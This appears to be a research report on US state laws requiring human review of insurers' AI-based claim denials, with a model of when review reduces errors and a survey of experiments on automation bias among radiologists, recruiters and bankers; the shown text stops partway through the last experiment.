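| Enacted | Illinois (2024), Arizona HB 2175, Maryland HB 820, Nebraska LB 77 and Texas SB 815 (all 2025), Alabama SB 63 (April 2026) |
| Starting on 1 January 2027 | Colorado HB26-1139, Georgia SB 444, Utah SB 319 |
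| Not passed by 2 July 2026 | Pennsylvania HB 1925, Oklahoma HB 3675 |
| Failed in 2026 | Florida HB 527, Louisiana SB 246, New Hampshire HB 1406 |

### Who has to make the denial

In California, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues of the case may make the final decision on medical necessity. Insurers there may not use AI alone to deny, delay or modify care. A licensed dermatologist who signs refusals of heart surgery would probably not meet the competence requirement.

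Illinois requires the reviewer to be a "clinical peer", broadly a professional in the same line of practice as the doctor who asked for the treatment. In Iowa the reviewer may be a clinical peer or another qualified reviewer, depending on who made the request. Iowa's insurers can still use AI for the initial review, but the restriction on its use covers downgrades as well as denials and delays. It therefore applies when an insurer approves 14 days of rehabilitation and the surgeon asked for 21, even if the insurer calls this a partial approval.

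Georgia's law is worded more loosely. A qualified person must conduct the review before AI can issue a denial, and a clinical peer must take part in it. AI may not supersede the peer's judgment. That rule protects a peer who disagrees with the software but does little to stop a peer from agreeing with it without examining the claim.

Todd Jones, a Georgia legislator, raised this problem while the bill was in committee. He said in WSB-TV's *Lawmakers want to limit how health insurance companies use AI* that a clinical peer could review each case "for a microsecond" and sign. Kay Kirkpatrick, a state senator and retired surgeon, sponsored the bill because she wants a doctor to look at a patient's information before an insurer says no.

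Jones's objection applies to most laws that forbid using AI as the "sole" basis for a denial. An insurer can argue that the software is no longer the sole basis once a nurse has clicked to approve the denial. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen would require a person to sign off but would not specify how much review is enough. He expects people to grow lax and approve whatever the computer suggests.

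Washington's lawmakers dealt with part of the problem by requiring the licensed professional to review the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The nurse in the rehabilitation case never saw the surgeon's letter, so her insurer would break this rule however long she spent on the file. A regulator could establish from the computer's access records that she hadn't opened it, without judging how hard she thought.

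The same law covers older software. Insurers may use algorithms to approve requests, but may not use them to deny care on medical grounds without human review. Without the reference to algorithms, a fixed rule that rejects every scan ordered within 30 days of the last one might fall outside the law, because Washington defines AI as machine learning and related techniques.

Colorado's law, *House Bill 26-1139* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), requires a licensed or regulated professional to review and approve a medical denial. The insurer must also check the plan's terms of coverage. The automated tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. A prediction based only on the average stay of other people of the same age would not meet this requirement, even if a physician approved the result.

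Texas has gone further, at least on one reading of its law. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, insurers there may not use AI to make medical denials and may use it only for administrative support or fraud detection. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes a milder law, which forbids automated denials without human oversight. The difference matters to an insurer whose software recommends a denial that a doctor then signs.

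### The rule on downcoding

Indiana regulates downcoding, in which an insurer changes the code on a doctor's bill to one that pays less. For example, a doctor bills for a long, complex consultation and the insurer pays for a short one. Patients may never notice, and much of the loss falls on the doctor.

Under the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026), an insurer may not downcode a claim on medical-necessity grounds solely by automated means. An employee or contractor must review the patient's medical record. The Act is stricter than many of the other laws about what the reviewer must read, but less strict about who may do the review. Unlike California's law, it does not require a clinical licence. The Indiana State Medical Association's *New Indiana health care laws took effect July 1* lists the Act among the new protections for physicians.

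Indiana's Act also bars doctors from using an automated tool to submit a claim unless a provider or someone else involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it. The state requires human review by both doctors and insurers because software can help a practice bill at higher rates and help an insurer pay at lower ones. The Act doesn't apply to Medicaid.

### Whether the reviewer must judge independently

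A reviewer can read the whole file and still start from the automated system's output. Some legislatures have tried to prevent this by requiring reviewers to use independent judgment.

Arizona requires a health care provider to review a claim or prior authorization request independently, without relying solely on any other source, before the insurer denies it. Utah will require anyone who makes a medical denial at the prior authorization stage to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from other sources, which would include AI.

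Pennsylvania's bill would require a provider to review the patient's records and document an assessment before any decision, and to exercise judgment independent of the AI's recommendation before a denial. Oklahoma's bill would require a "qualified human professional" to review every decision, but Mondaq points out that it wouldn't require independent judgment or stop the professional from relying on the AI's output. The nurse who accepts every prediction could comply with Oklahoma's bill if she opened each case and had the right qualifications. Under Pennsylvania's bill, her insurer would need a documented assessment from her that didn't simply repeat the prediction.

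As of 5 May 2026, the Pennsylvania House had set its bill aside ("laid it on the table"). National Law Review reported in July that Oklahoma's bill was also still pending.

Even a strong independence rule is hard to enforce, because frequent agreement with the tool proves little by itself and a documented assessment can be boilerplate. The best evidence of independence would be a record of the reviewer's own answer, made before the insurer's system displays the tool's recommendation. An inspector could then compare the two. None of these independence requirements prescribes that order.

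### What insurers disclose and regulators can inspect

Some disclosure duties serve patients, who need to know whom to challenge, and others serve regulators, who need to see patterns across thousands of cases.

In Washington, a denial notice must give the credentials, board certifications and specialties of the provider who had clinical oversight of the decision. The patient and the requesting doctor receive this information, so a surgeon can see if a paediatrician reviewed a knee operation. Iowa also requires a written statement of the reviewer's qualifications, but the insurer sends it only to the doctor. Indiana makes insurers disclose when they used AI to deny a prior authorization or downcode a claim. Georgia's new law does not explicitly require anyone to tell patients or doctors about AI.

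Other duties require insurers to disclose their general use of AI. Nebraska's insurers must tell doctors and patients that they use it in utilization review and explain this on their websites. Utah's must disclose it to the state insurance department from January 2027 and publish their prior authorization requirements in plain language. A patient may learn from such a notice that AI is used somewhere in the process, but not whether anyone read her file.

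Insurers in Washington must also report the percentage of their prior authorization denials made with the help of AI. This figure will help the regulator see how widely insurers use AI, but it won't show how often reviewers override it.

Colorado requires insurers to tell regulators where in the process they use AI, what qualifications reviewers have and whether a person must approve a denial. The AI system must also produce and keep audit logs. An examiner could use these logs to reconstruct what the system recommended in a disputed case, provided the insurer also recorded what the reviewer did with that recommendation.

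Texas allows its insurance commissioner to audit and inspect an insurer's use of automated decision systems in utilization review at any time. Maryland also requires AI tools to be open to inspection. Under Washington's narrower law, an insurer's policies and procedures for AI use are open to audit. An insurer can have an excellent written procedure and still use a tool that repeatedly misreads scans, so an auditor would need to look beyond the documents.

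### Florida's bill for every kind of claim

These laws build on health insurance rules, and nearly all of them concern medical necessity. Motor and home insurance have no clinical peers and no comparable system of utilization review to amend. For these lines, regulators rely on general rules about fair claims handling and guidance such as the commissioners' model bulletin on AI, which applies to all lines of insurance.

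Florida came close to a broader rule. The bill, HB 527, covered most insurers, health maintenance organizations (a type of health plan) and carriers that insure workers against injury on the job. The Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a staff analysis from February, describes what they would have had to do before denying or reducing a claim. A person with legal authority to adjust or deny claims would have to:

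- analyse the claim independently of any AI system or algorithm
- check the accuracy of the software's output
- decide that the policy did not cover the claim or did not justify full payment

The insurer would also have had to record who made the decision, when and why, including any information the software supplied. It would have had to affirm in the denial letter that AI was not the sole basis for the denial. An earlier version required the letter to include the reviewer's name, but a committee replaced the name with an identification number and contact details.

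The independent analysis was probably the most expensive part. If software attributed half the damage in 80 photographs of a storm-damaged roof to old wear, the adjuster would need to work through the photographs and the policy separately, not just check that conclusion. Insurers could still have paid claims in full without this work. But many owners receive less than they ask for after a hurricane, so reviews of reduced payments alone could have kept a claims department busy.

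The bill's sponsor, Hillary Cassel, is a lawyer for policyholders. She said the 2024 shooting of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive partly prompted the bill, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She also referred to reports that most of the company's AI-based denials contained errors. This claim resembles an allegation in a pending lawsuit against the company rather than an established finding, and it concerns health insurance, so it is weak evidence about home and car insurance.

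Cassel's legal argument was stronger. At a hearing in October 2025, she asked industry witnesses which Florida law prevented an insurer from relying solely on AI to deny a claim. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Thomas Koval of the Florida Insurance Council did not answer directly. Paul Martin, who represented a national association of mutual insurers, replied that an insurer may not use AI to do anything the law forbids a person to do on its behalf, and that the insurer "is always responsible".

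House staff later confirmed that Florida's insurance code contained no rules on AI, though its claims-handling rules still bound insurers, so both sides were partly right. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a roof is liable whether a person or a program made the decision. But liability usually matters only if the homeowner challenges the refusal, while Cassel's bill would have required a person to review the file even if the homeowner never complained.

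A representative of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association also raised practical objections, arguing that limits on AI could slow claims and that AI can reduce errors. Hospitals and doctors, who submit claims themselves, supported the bill, according to WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025). The state's insurance regulator saw no need to eliminate AI but wanted insurers to use it responsibly and tell the regulator about it. The business lobby Associated Industries of Florida warned in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) that the extra documents and manual reviews would raise costs and reduce the efficiency AI offers.

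The Florida House passed the bill 108 to 0 on 5 March 2026, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 527*, 2026). A companion bill had been in the Senate since October, but its entry lists no committee action beyond referral (Florida Senate, *SB 202*, 2025).

No senator cast a recorded vote on either bill, so it is unclear why they failed. Business opposition and a late arrival in the Senate are both plausible reasons. General hostility to state AI rules is a weaker explanation, because the Senate passed a separate "AI Bill of Rights" in the same session. The House never took up that bill, and its speaker preferred federal regulation, according to WPTV's *Not dead yet*.

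### The federal attempt to override state laws

Federal law can displace state law, a power called preemption. Health insurers are among those who want Congress to use it to set a single national standard for AI. AHIP, their main trade group, told KFF Health News that it wanted a "consistent, national approach", and a group of nonprofit health plans complained that a patchwork of rules takes time away from getting patients the right care.

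In July 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, House leaders dropped a second attempt from the annual defence bill. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" AI laws could lose some federal broadband money under it.

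State insurance law is unusually well protected from federal preemption. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, courts may not read a federal law as overriding a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal law deals specifically with insurance. Law360's *What Trump order limiting state AI regs means for insurers* (2025) concludes that the December 2025 executive order should have no direct effect on state rules for insurers' use of AI. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026) adds that preemption has to originate with Congress, so an agency can't displace state law without legislation that empowers it.

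Despite this protection, Congress could override the states by passing an AI law that clearly covered the business of insurance, as Carlton Fields explains in *AI executive order calls for changes*. State commissioners oppose that. In their association's brief, *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) argue that existing insurance laws apply whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision.

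The threat of a lawsuit may still discourage states, and the National Health Law Program expects some to choose weaker rules. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's general AI law, the state replaced it in May 2026 with one based on giving people notice. But less than three weeks later, the governor signed the separate law requiring human review of medical denials.

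In March 2026, a White House legislative framework urged Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave room for general consumer protection. Rules on claims review could fall into either category. In July, the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws are already preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal actions over the past year was a statute.

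The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would probably not change claims rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bill covers only developers who train very large models. The bill also preserves state rules for firms that deploy AI, which would normally include an insurer that buys a claims tool. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed going further by preserving any state law that is more protective.

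According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which makes broad preemption less likely. But at a panel on 1 December, a technology trade group again asked for one national standard, while a Republican legislator from Utah defended the states' right to experiment (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For now, the state laws on human review remain enforceable. A federal law that preserved all of them would not by itself extend them to workers in self-funded plans, because ERISA already largely shields those plans from state regulation.

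## How to work out whether human review reduces errors

Human reviewers can add mistakes as well as remove them, because anyone who can reverse a wrong denial can also reverse a correct one. Laws that require a person to review a denial rest on the assumption that the person will remove mistakes, but CNIL (2024), the French data-protection authority, warns that human intervention sometimes worsens an automated system's results, through automation bias or the opposite habit, rejecting the system's suggestions on principle. Whether review reduces errors on balance depends on three rates.

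### The break-even error rate

When software proposes a batch of denials, the rates that matter are:

- *e*, the share of proposed denials that are wrong
- *d*, the detection rate, or the share of those wrong denials that the reviewer corrects
- *f*, the share of correct denials that the reviewer wrongly reverses

For each proposed denial, review removes *e* × *d* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. The number of errors therefore falls only if

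*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *e* gives *e* × (*d* + *f*) > *f*. Review reduces errors when *e* is above *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), the break-even error rate.

A hypothetical insurer's software proposes 10,000 denials a month, of which 8% are wrong. Reviewers read all of them, correcting 30% of the 800 wrong denials and reversing 2% of the 9,200 correct ones. They fix 240 errors and make 184 new ones, which leaves 744 errors, only 56 fewer than without review. The new errors offset most of the corrections because the 2% rate applies to more than eleven times as many cases as the 30% rate.

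The break-even rate for these reviewers is 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or 6.25%. If the insurer buys better software that is wrong only 4% of the time, the same people correct 120 denials and wrongly reverse 192, so their review raises the number of errors from 400 to 472.

Detection might not stay at 30% after the upgrade either. In a test of commercial face-recognition software, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but people had more trouble spotting the rest. If better claims software also left mostly subtle mistakes and detection halved to 15%, the break-even rate would rise to almost 12%.

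### Giving wrongful denials more weight

So far a wrongful denial and a wrongful payment have counted the same, but most people would think it worse to refuse someone a needed operation than to pay for an unnecessary one. If a wrongful denial does *w* times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the break-even rate becomes *f* ÷ (*w* × *d* + *f*).

With a weight of 5, the example's break-even rate falls from 6.25% to about 1.3%, so review is worthwhile even with the better software. It corrects 120 wrongful denials, which count as 600, and introduces 192 wrongful payments. Review therefore reduces the total harm even though it increases the total number of errors.

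There is no formula for the weight. Ending hospital care too early might deserve 50, and a dispute over €40 of a bumper repair might deserve 1. The insurer should at least tell its reviewers which mistake is worse. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, suggests covering this in reviewers' training.

The weight has the opposite effect when people review proposed payments, because a reviewer who wrongly reverses a payment creates a wrongful denial. With the same detection and false-reversal rates and a weight of 5, reviewing payments would reduce harm only if more than 25% of them were wrong.

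### Why the override rate misleads

Insurers can easily count overrides. In the first month of the example, reviewers changed 424 of 10,000 proposals, an override rate of 4.24%.

Now suppose a careless team corrects only 7% of the wrong denials and reverses 4% of the correct ones. It fixes 56 errors and makes 368 new ones, which again comes to 424 changes and an override rate of 4.24%. But it leaves 1,112 errors, more than the 800 the insurer would have had without review. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two teams apart.

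A very low override rate is more informative, provided the insurer knows how often the software is wrong. In the earlier rehabilitation case, the nurses had extended cover in two of 400 cases. If the prediction was too short in 32 of the 400 (8%), the nurses corrected at most two of those 32 errors, or about 6%. For this reason, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends comparing override rates with the machine's measured error rate.

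The rate at which reviewers agree with a system is not enough alone to tell whether they catch its errors. EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Police who caught every error would also have followed 95% of the recommendations if 95% of them were right.

### Tests that do measure detection

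The most direct test is for the insurer to put some denials it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' normal queue and count how many they correct. It also needs to include denials it knows to be right, so that it can measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, which also helps to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare.

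*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to make errors for testing reviewers. An insurer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes unlike the software's own. Or it can reuse real mistakes that people have caught, which look natural but leave out the kinds that nobody has caught. If the planted errors are obvious, the test will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers miss a planted denial, the insurer has to withdraw it before the claimant receives the letter.

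The insurer should count an error as caught only when the reviewer changes the decision, because disagreement alone doesn't help the claimant. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct ratings, but they rarely changed their own ratings afterwards.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%. If they also wrongly reverse 2% of correct decisions, the software error rate at which review breaks even could be anywhere from 4.9% to 8.7%. An insurer whose software is wrong 8% of the time still wouldn't know whether review helps. About 400 planted errors would narrow the range enough to tell.

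Planted errors can also give reviewers a reason to check carefully. When 99% of proposals are right, a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate. Yin and colleagues prove that, in their model, if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep reviewers careful grows without limit as errors become rarer. A bonus for catching planted errors avoids this problem because the employer controls how often those errors appear.

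Another option is blind second review, in which a second person decides the same claim without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's. If the two reviewers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the insurer doesn't know which. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a single judgement per case generally can't establish true accuracy when nobody knows how reliable the judge is. Someone more expert has to settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements, since two adjusters can misread a policy in the same way.

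Finally, the insurer can have experts redo a random sample of finished cases. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example. The sample has to include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software, because the missed errors are in those cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends including them. In the worked example, about 57 of 100 audited overrides would be justified, compared with 13 for the careless team, and about 29 of 500 audited denials that reviewers upheld would be wrong. The insurer can estimate *e*, *d* and *f* by scaling both results up to the whole month.

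### Minutes and staff

If reviewing a denial takes 12 minutes, reviewing 10,000 denials a month takes 2,000 hours. An insurer whose reviewers each have 130 hours a month for casework needs about 16 of them. If it has only four, it has allowed about three minutes a file, even if its written procedures require more.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that a reviewer finds a constant fraction of the remaining errors in each extra minute of checking. A reviewer who finds 30% of wrong denials in 12 minutes would then find 51% in 24 minutes and 66% in 36. Doubling the time would lower the break-even rate in the example from 6.25% to 3.8%, if false reversals stayed at 2%, but the insurer would need about 31 reviewers.

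Lijo also works out when checking stops being worth the time. In his illustration, a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while a missed error takes 600 minutes to deal with later. Checking then saves time as long as more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate was below that threshold, a firm would have to audit 352 outputs and find no errors.

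In insurance, most of those 600 minutes would fall on the claimant. If the insurer's own share were only 60 minutes, an insurer following the same formula would stop checking at an error rate of 10%. Lijo's model also somewhat overstates the benefit of checking because it has no false reversals.

Good tools can make human review both faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that pointed people to the relevant passages in court files. They worked 24% to 34% faster, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points.

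### Which cases to send to a person

Review by exception saves time by sending people fewer files, usually those with low-confidence predictions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives a more exact rule, which is to hand over a case when the person is more likely than the software to be right. Under this rule, an unclear scan should not go to an adjuster who would only be guessing, but a nurse who has information the software lacks should review even a fairly confident prediction.

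Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of division on fact-checking. They asked people recruited online to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it.

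The researchers then let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people only those it rated between 33% and 69% likely to be true. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people decided every statement with the AI's help and about 73.3% for the AI alone. Average human time per statement fell from 45 seconds to 20. Hiding the AI's estimate from people made no significant difference on the statements they received, which suggests that an insurer might lose little by having reviewers judge hard claims without seeing the AI's estimate.

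The main problem here was that people trusted their own information too much and overruled correct answers, not automation bias, so their weakness was closer to a high *f* than a low *d*. Professional claims reviewers may behave differently. The experiment also counted both kinds of error equally, and its AI was calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely were true. A claims model trained on an insurer's past denials can be confidently wrong, and under this division nobody would check those errors.

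The weighting can also reverse the result. Suppose the software in the example marks 2,000 of its 10,000 denials as low-confidence, and these contain 500 of the 800 errors. The table assumes that false reversals stay at 2% and that detection depends only on the minutes per file.

| What people review | Hours | Wrongful denials left | Wrongful payments added | Total errors | Harm, with a weight of 5 |
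|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Every denial, 12 minutes each | 2,000 | 560 | 184 | 744 | 2,984 |
| Low-confidence denials, 12 minutes each | 400 | 650 | 30 | 680 | 3,280 |
| Low-confidence denials, 24 minutes each | 800 | 545 | 30 | 575 | 2,755 |

Reviewing only the low-confidence files, for 12 minutes each, produces fewer errors than reviewing every file, but it leaves 90 more people wrongly denied and does more harm overall. Spending 24 minutes on each low-confidence file results in fewer errors and less harm than full review, and takes less than half the hours.

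All this works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, yet one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6% to reach the same reliability. An insurer comparing two products by accuracy alone would miss the difference in how much review they need.

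Ordinary review of some of the remaining cases can catch errors the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food benefits. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their accuracy target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it with ordinary review added.

Where the law requires a person to review every medical denial, insurers can still use the same reasoning to decide how long reviewers should spend on each file.

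### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula does not account for information that a good reviewer can add to the file. A nurse who phones the ward may learn that the patient's wound is infected, which was not in the information available to the software. An auditor who later reads only the original file might count the nurse's reversal as a mistake, so the auditor needs to see her notes too.

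Review can also change *e*. An insurer that expects its reviewers to document bad denials may configure the software more carefully. The EDPS warns that organisations may instead test their systems less thoroughly because they expect people to catch the errors.

Claimants also have an interest in being heard. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a process for objecting to automated decisions restores people's status and dignity, beyond any technical purpose it serves. A driver may want to explain the accident to someone who can change the decision, even if that person upholds the refusal. Where the GDPR gives claimants a right to human intervention, they keep it even if the software's error rate falls below 6.25%.

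## Experiments on whether people catch wrong machine advice

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an insurer's adjusters or medical reviewers catch planted wrong denials. Realistic values for the break-even formula therefore have to come from experiments on radiologists, pathologists, bankers and recruiters. Some of these people accepted wrong advice that they would have rejected on their own, and others overrode advice that was better than their own judgement.

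### The nearest test at an insurer

One field experiment took place at an insurer, but it tested something narrower. Chilean law requires companies to insure their workers against accidents at work. At ACHS, the largest private non-profit insurer, a clinic doctor decides whether an injury is work-related. If it is, the patient gets treatment, rehabilitation and full pay for every lost workday.

In November 2019, ACHS added a pop-up alert to doctors' screens in 25 randomly chosen clinics out of its 82. The alert appeared when a doctor entered a diagnosis that ACHS doctors had seldom covered, and it warned that the case was probably ineligible. Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, compared these clinics with the others until February 2020. For the diagnoses that triggered the alert, doctors granted cover in 3.9 percentage points fewer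 visits, from a baseline of 35%. A committee in each clinic checks the previous day's decisions, and its reversals fell by about two percentage points, from 3%.

The researchers treat the drop in reversals as a sign of better decisions. But nearly all the reversals were of approvals. The committee reversed refusals in only 0.3% of visits, so the experiment provides little evidence about wrongful denials. The results also raise doubt about whether decisions improved. If doctors approved about four fewer cases in 100 and the committee overturned two fewer, then about two patients in 100 lost cover that the committee would previously have let stand. Their claims may have been weak ones that the committee used to miss, or they may have been valid.

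The alert also contained nothing about the individual accident, although eligibility depends on how it happened. Doctors with longer service cut back more, even though they had less to learn from a message about past decisions. Some of them may have just wanted to comply.

Other research at insurers shows what an experiment would have to deal with, though it doesn't measure whether people catch errors. *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022) reports interviews with staff who used AI to classify claims. All but one misunderstood how the tool worked. Most thought it matched keywords, and some changed how they wrote to suit it. One didn't trust the AI at all but trusted colleagues to finish the case correctly. If everyone in a chain relies on the next person, a mistake can pass through several reviews.

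Claims staff also miss things without machine advice. In *AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (2025), a case study of one insurer, handlers flagged 68 items for possible investigation in 3,743 claims, which the firm's own experts considered too few. Competent people also disagree about the right answer. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on constructed claims, four claims experts worked in two pairs, and each pair agreed about 91% of the time. An experimenter who relied on one expert to judge whether a denial was wrong would therefore sometimes be mistaken.

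### How far other professions can stand in

A radiologist reading a scan does work close to that of a medical reviewer. A banker judging a loan from a few facts resembles an adjuster with a short claim file, and a recruiter with 44 CVs to review works through a queue, as claims handlers do.

The direction of these results probably carries over to claims review better than their size. In several of the experiments, the machine was wrong in 15% to 30% of cases, which gives people more reason to stay alert than a tool that is wrong once in 50. The participants also had no employer that gained from one answer over the other, whereas an insurer's reviewer works for the company that keeps the money when a claim is denied.

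### What researchers knew by 2024

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Psychologists distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A nurse who confirms a wrong denial makes an error of commission.

Clinicians have made similar errors. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which they accepted wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received drugs they didn't need.

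Ben Green (2022) used findings like these to criticize the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. Worse, in his view, the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

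Green wrote about government, but his criticism also applies to many American laws on medical denials, which don't require insurers to show that their reviewers catch mistakes. His argument is weaker against review that is meant to give claimants a chance to be heard.

Two years later, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

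### Radiologists with a better machine

The pooled result doesn't explain why people fail to benefit from a machine that outperforms them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, offer the most detailed answer so far. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the round, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the answers against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

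The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their answers 18% closer to the AI's, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and it slowed them down by about 4%. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

Gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others, so neither showed in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI's predicted probability of a condition was very low, and got worse when it was intermediate. Advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and worsened the judgments of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

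To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a person combines two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the person's own reading)

An ideal reasoner gives the AI's evidence and their own a weight of 1 each, and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

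An invented motor claim shows why the overlap matters. From the photographs, an adjuster puts the odds that a dent is new at 4 to 1. The photo tool's output points to an old dent and, on its own, would divide those odds by 8. But the tool used the same photographs, so its output adds only enough evidence to halve them. The correct odds are 2 to 1, and the insurer should pay. An adjuster who divides by the full 8 gets odds of 1 to 2 and refuses the claim.

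Underweighting alone is less dangerous. If the adjuster counts only what the tool adds and gives it half weight, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, and the decision is still right. In the researchers' model, a person who only underweights advice still benefits from it, but ignoring the overlap can leave a person worse off than having no advice.

The researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. Where the law requires a person to decide a medical denial, an insurer could take the second approach and hide the AI's recommendation from the reviewer.

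The AI was an academic model from 2019 that used only images, so a radiologist might add less to a current system that also uses the patient's history. "Accurate" means agreeing with five specialists, though the results held under several other definitions.

### Recruiters who could have copied the answer

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make less effort when the machine is better. In theory they would, because checking takes effort, and people check only when they doubt the machine's answer enough to make it worthwhile. Someone who minds the effort of checking as much as a 10% risk of error will accept any answer that seems more than 90% certain. A better machine produces more of these answers, and any mistakes among them go unchecked.

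Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applicants each on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey, so the real test scores were available. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter one of three AI tools or none, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The figures below cover the 32 applicants each recruiter judged after the practice rounds, and adjust for differences between recruiters.

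| Tool | Tool's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect AI | Over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each applicant. There is little evidence that they also made better decisions, and not enough to justify an insurer buying worse software. The one-point difference in accuracy between recruiters with the weaker AI and those with the better one could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, the difference was borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

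The table also shows that recruiters would have done better by accepting everything the better AI proposed. That would have made them right 85% of the time, but they were right 74% of the time, so they must have overridden a lot of correct advice. Even those whose instructions described the tool as almost always right scored around 15 points lower than they would have by accepting all its advice. More experienced recruiters gained more from the weaker AI and less from the near-perfect one, probably because they relied more on their own judgement in both cases.

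### Bankers with the final say

Giving a person the final say seems to have done little harm in an experiment at a large German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 bankers to assess ten personal loans each, using seven facts per loan. The bankers rated the risk and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both answers. They could earn money for correct recommendations.

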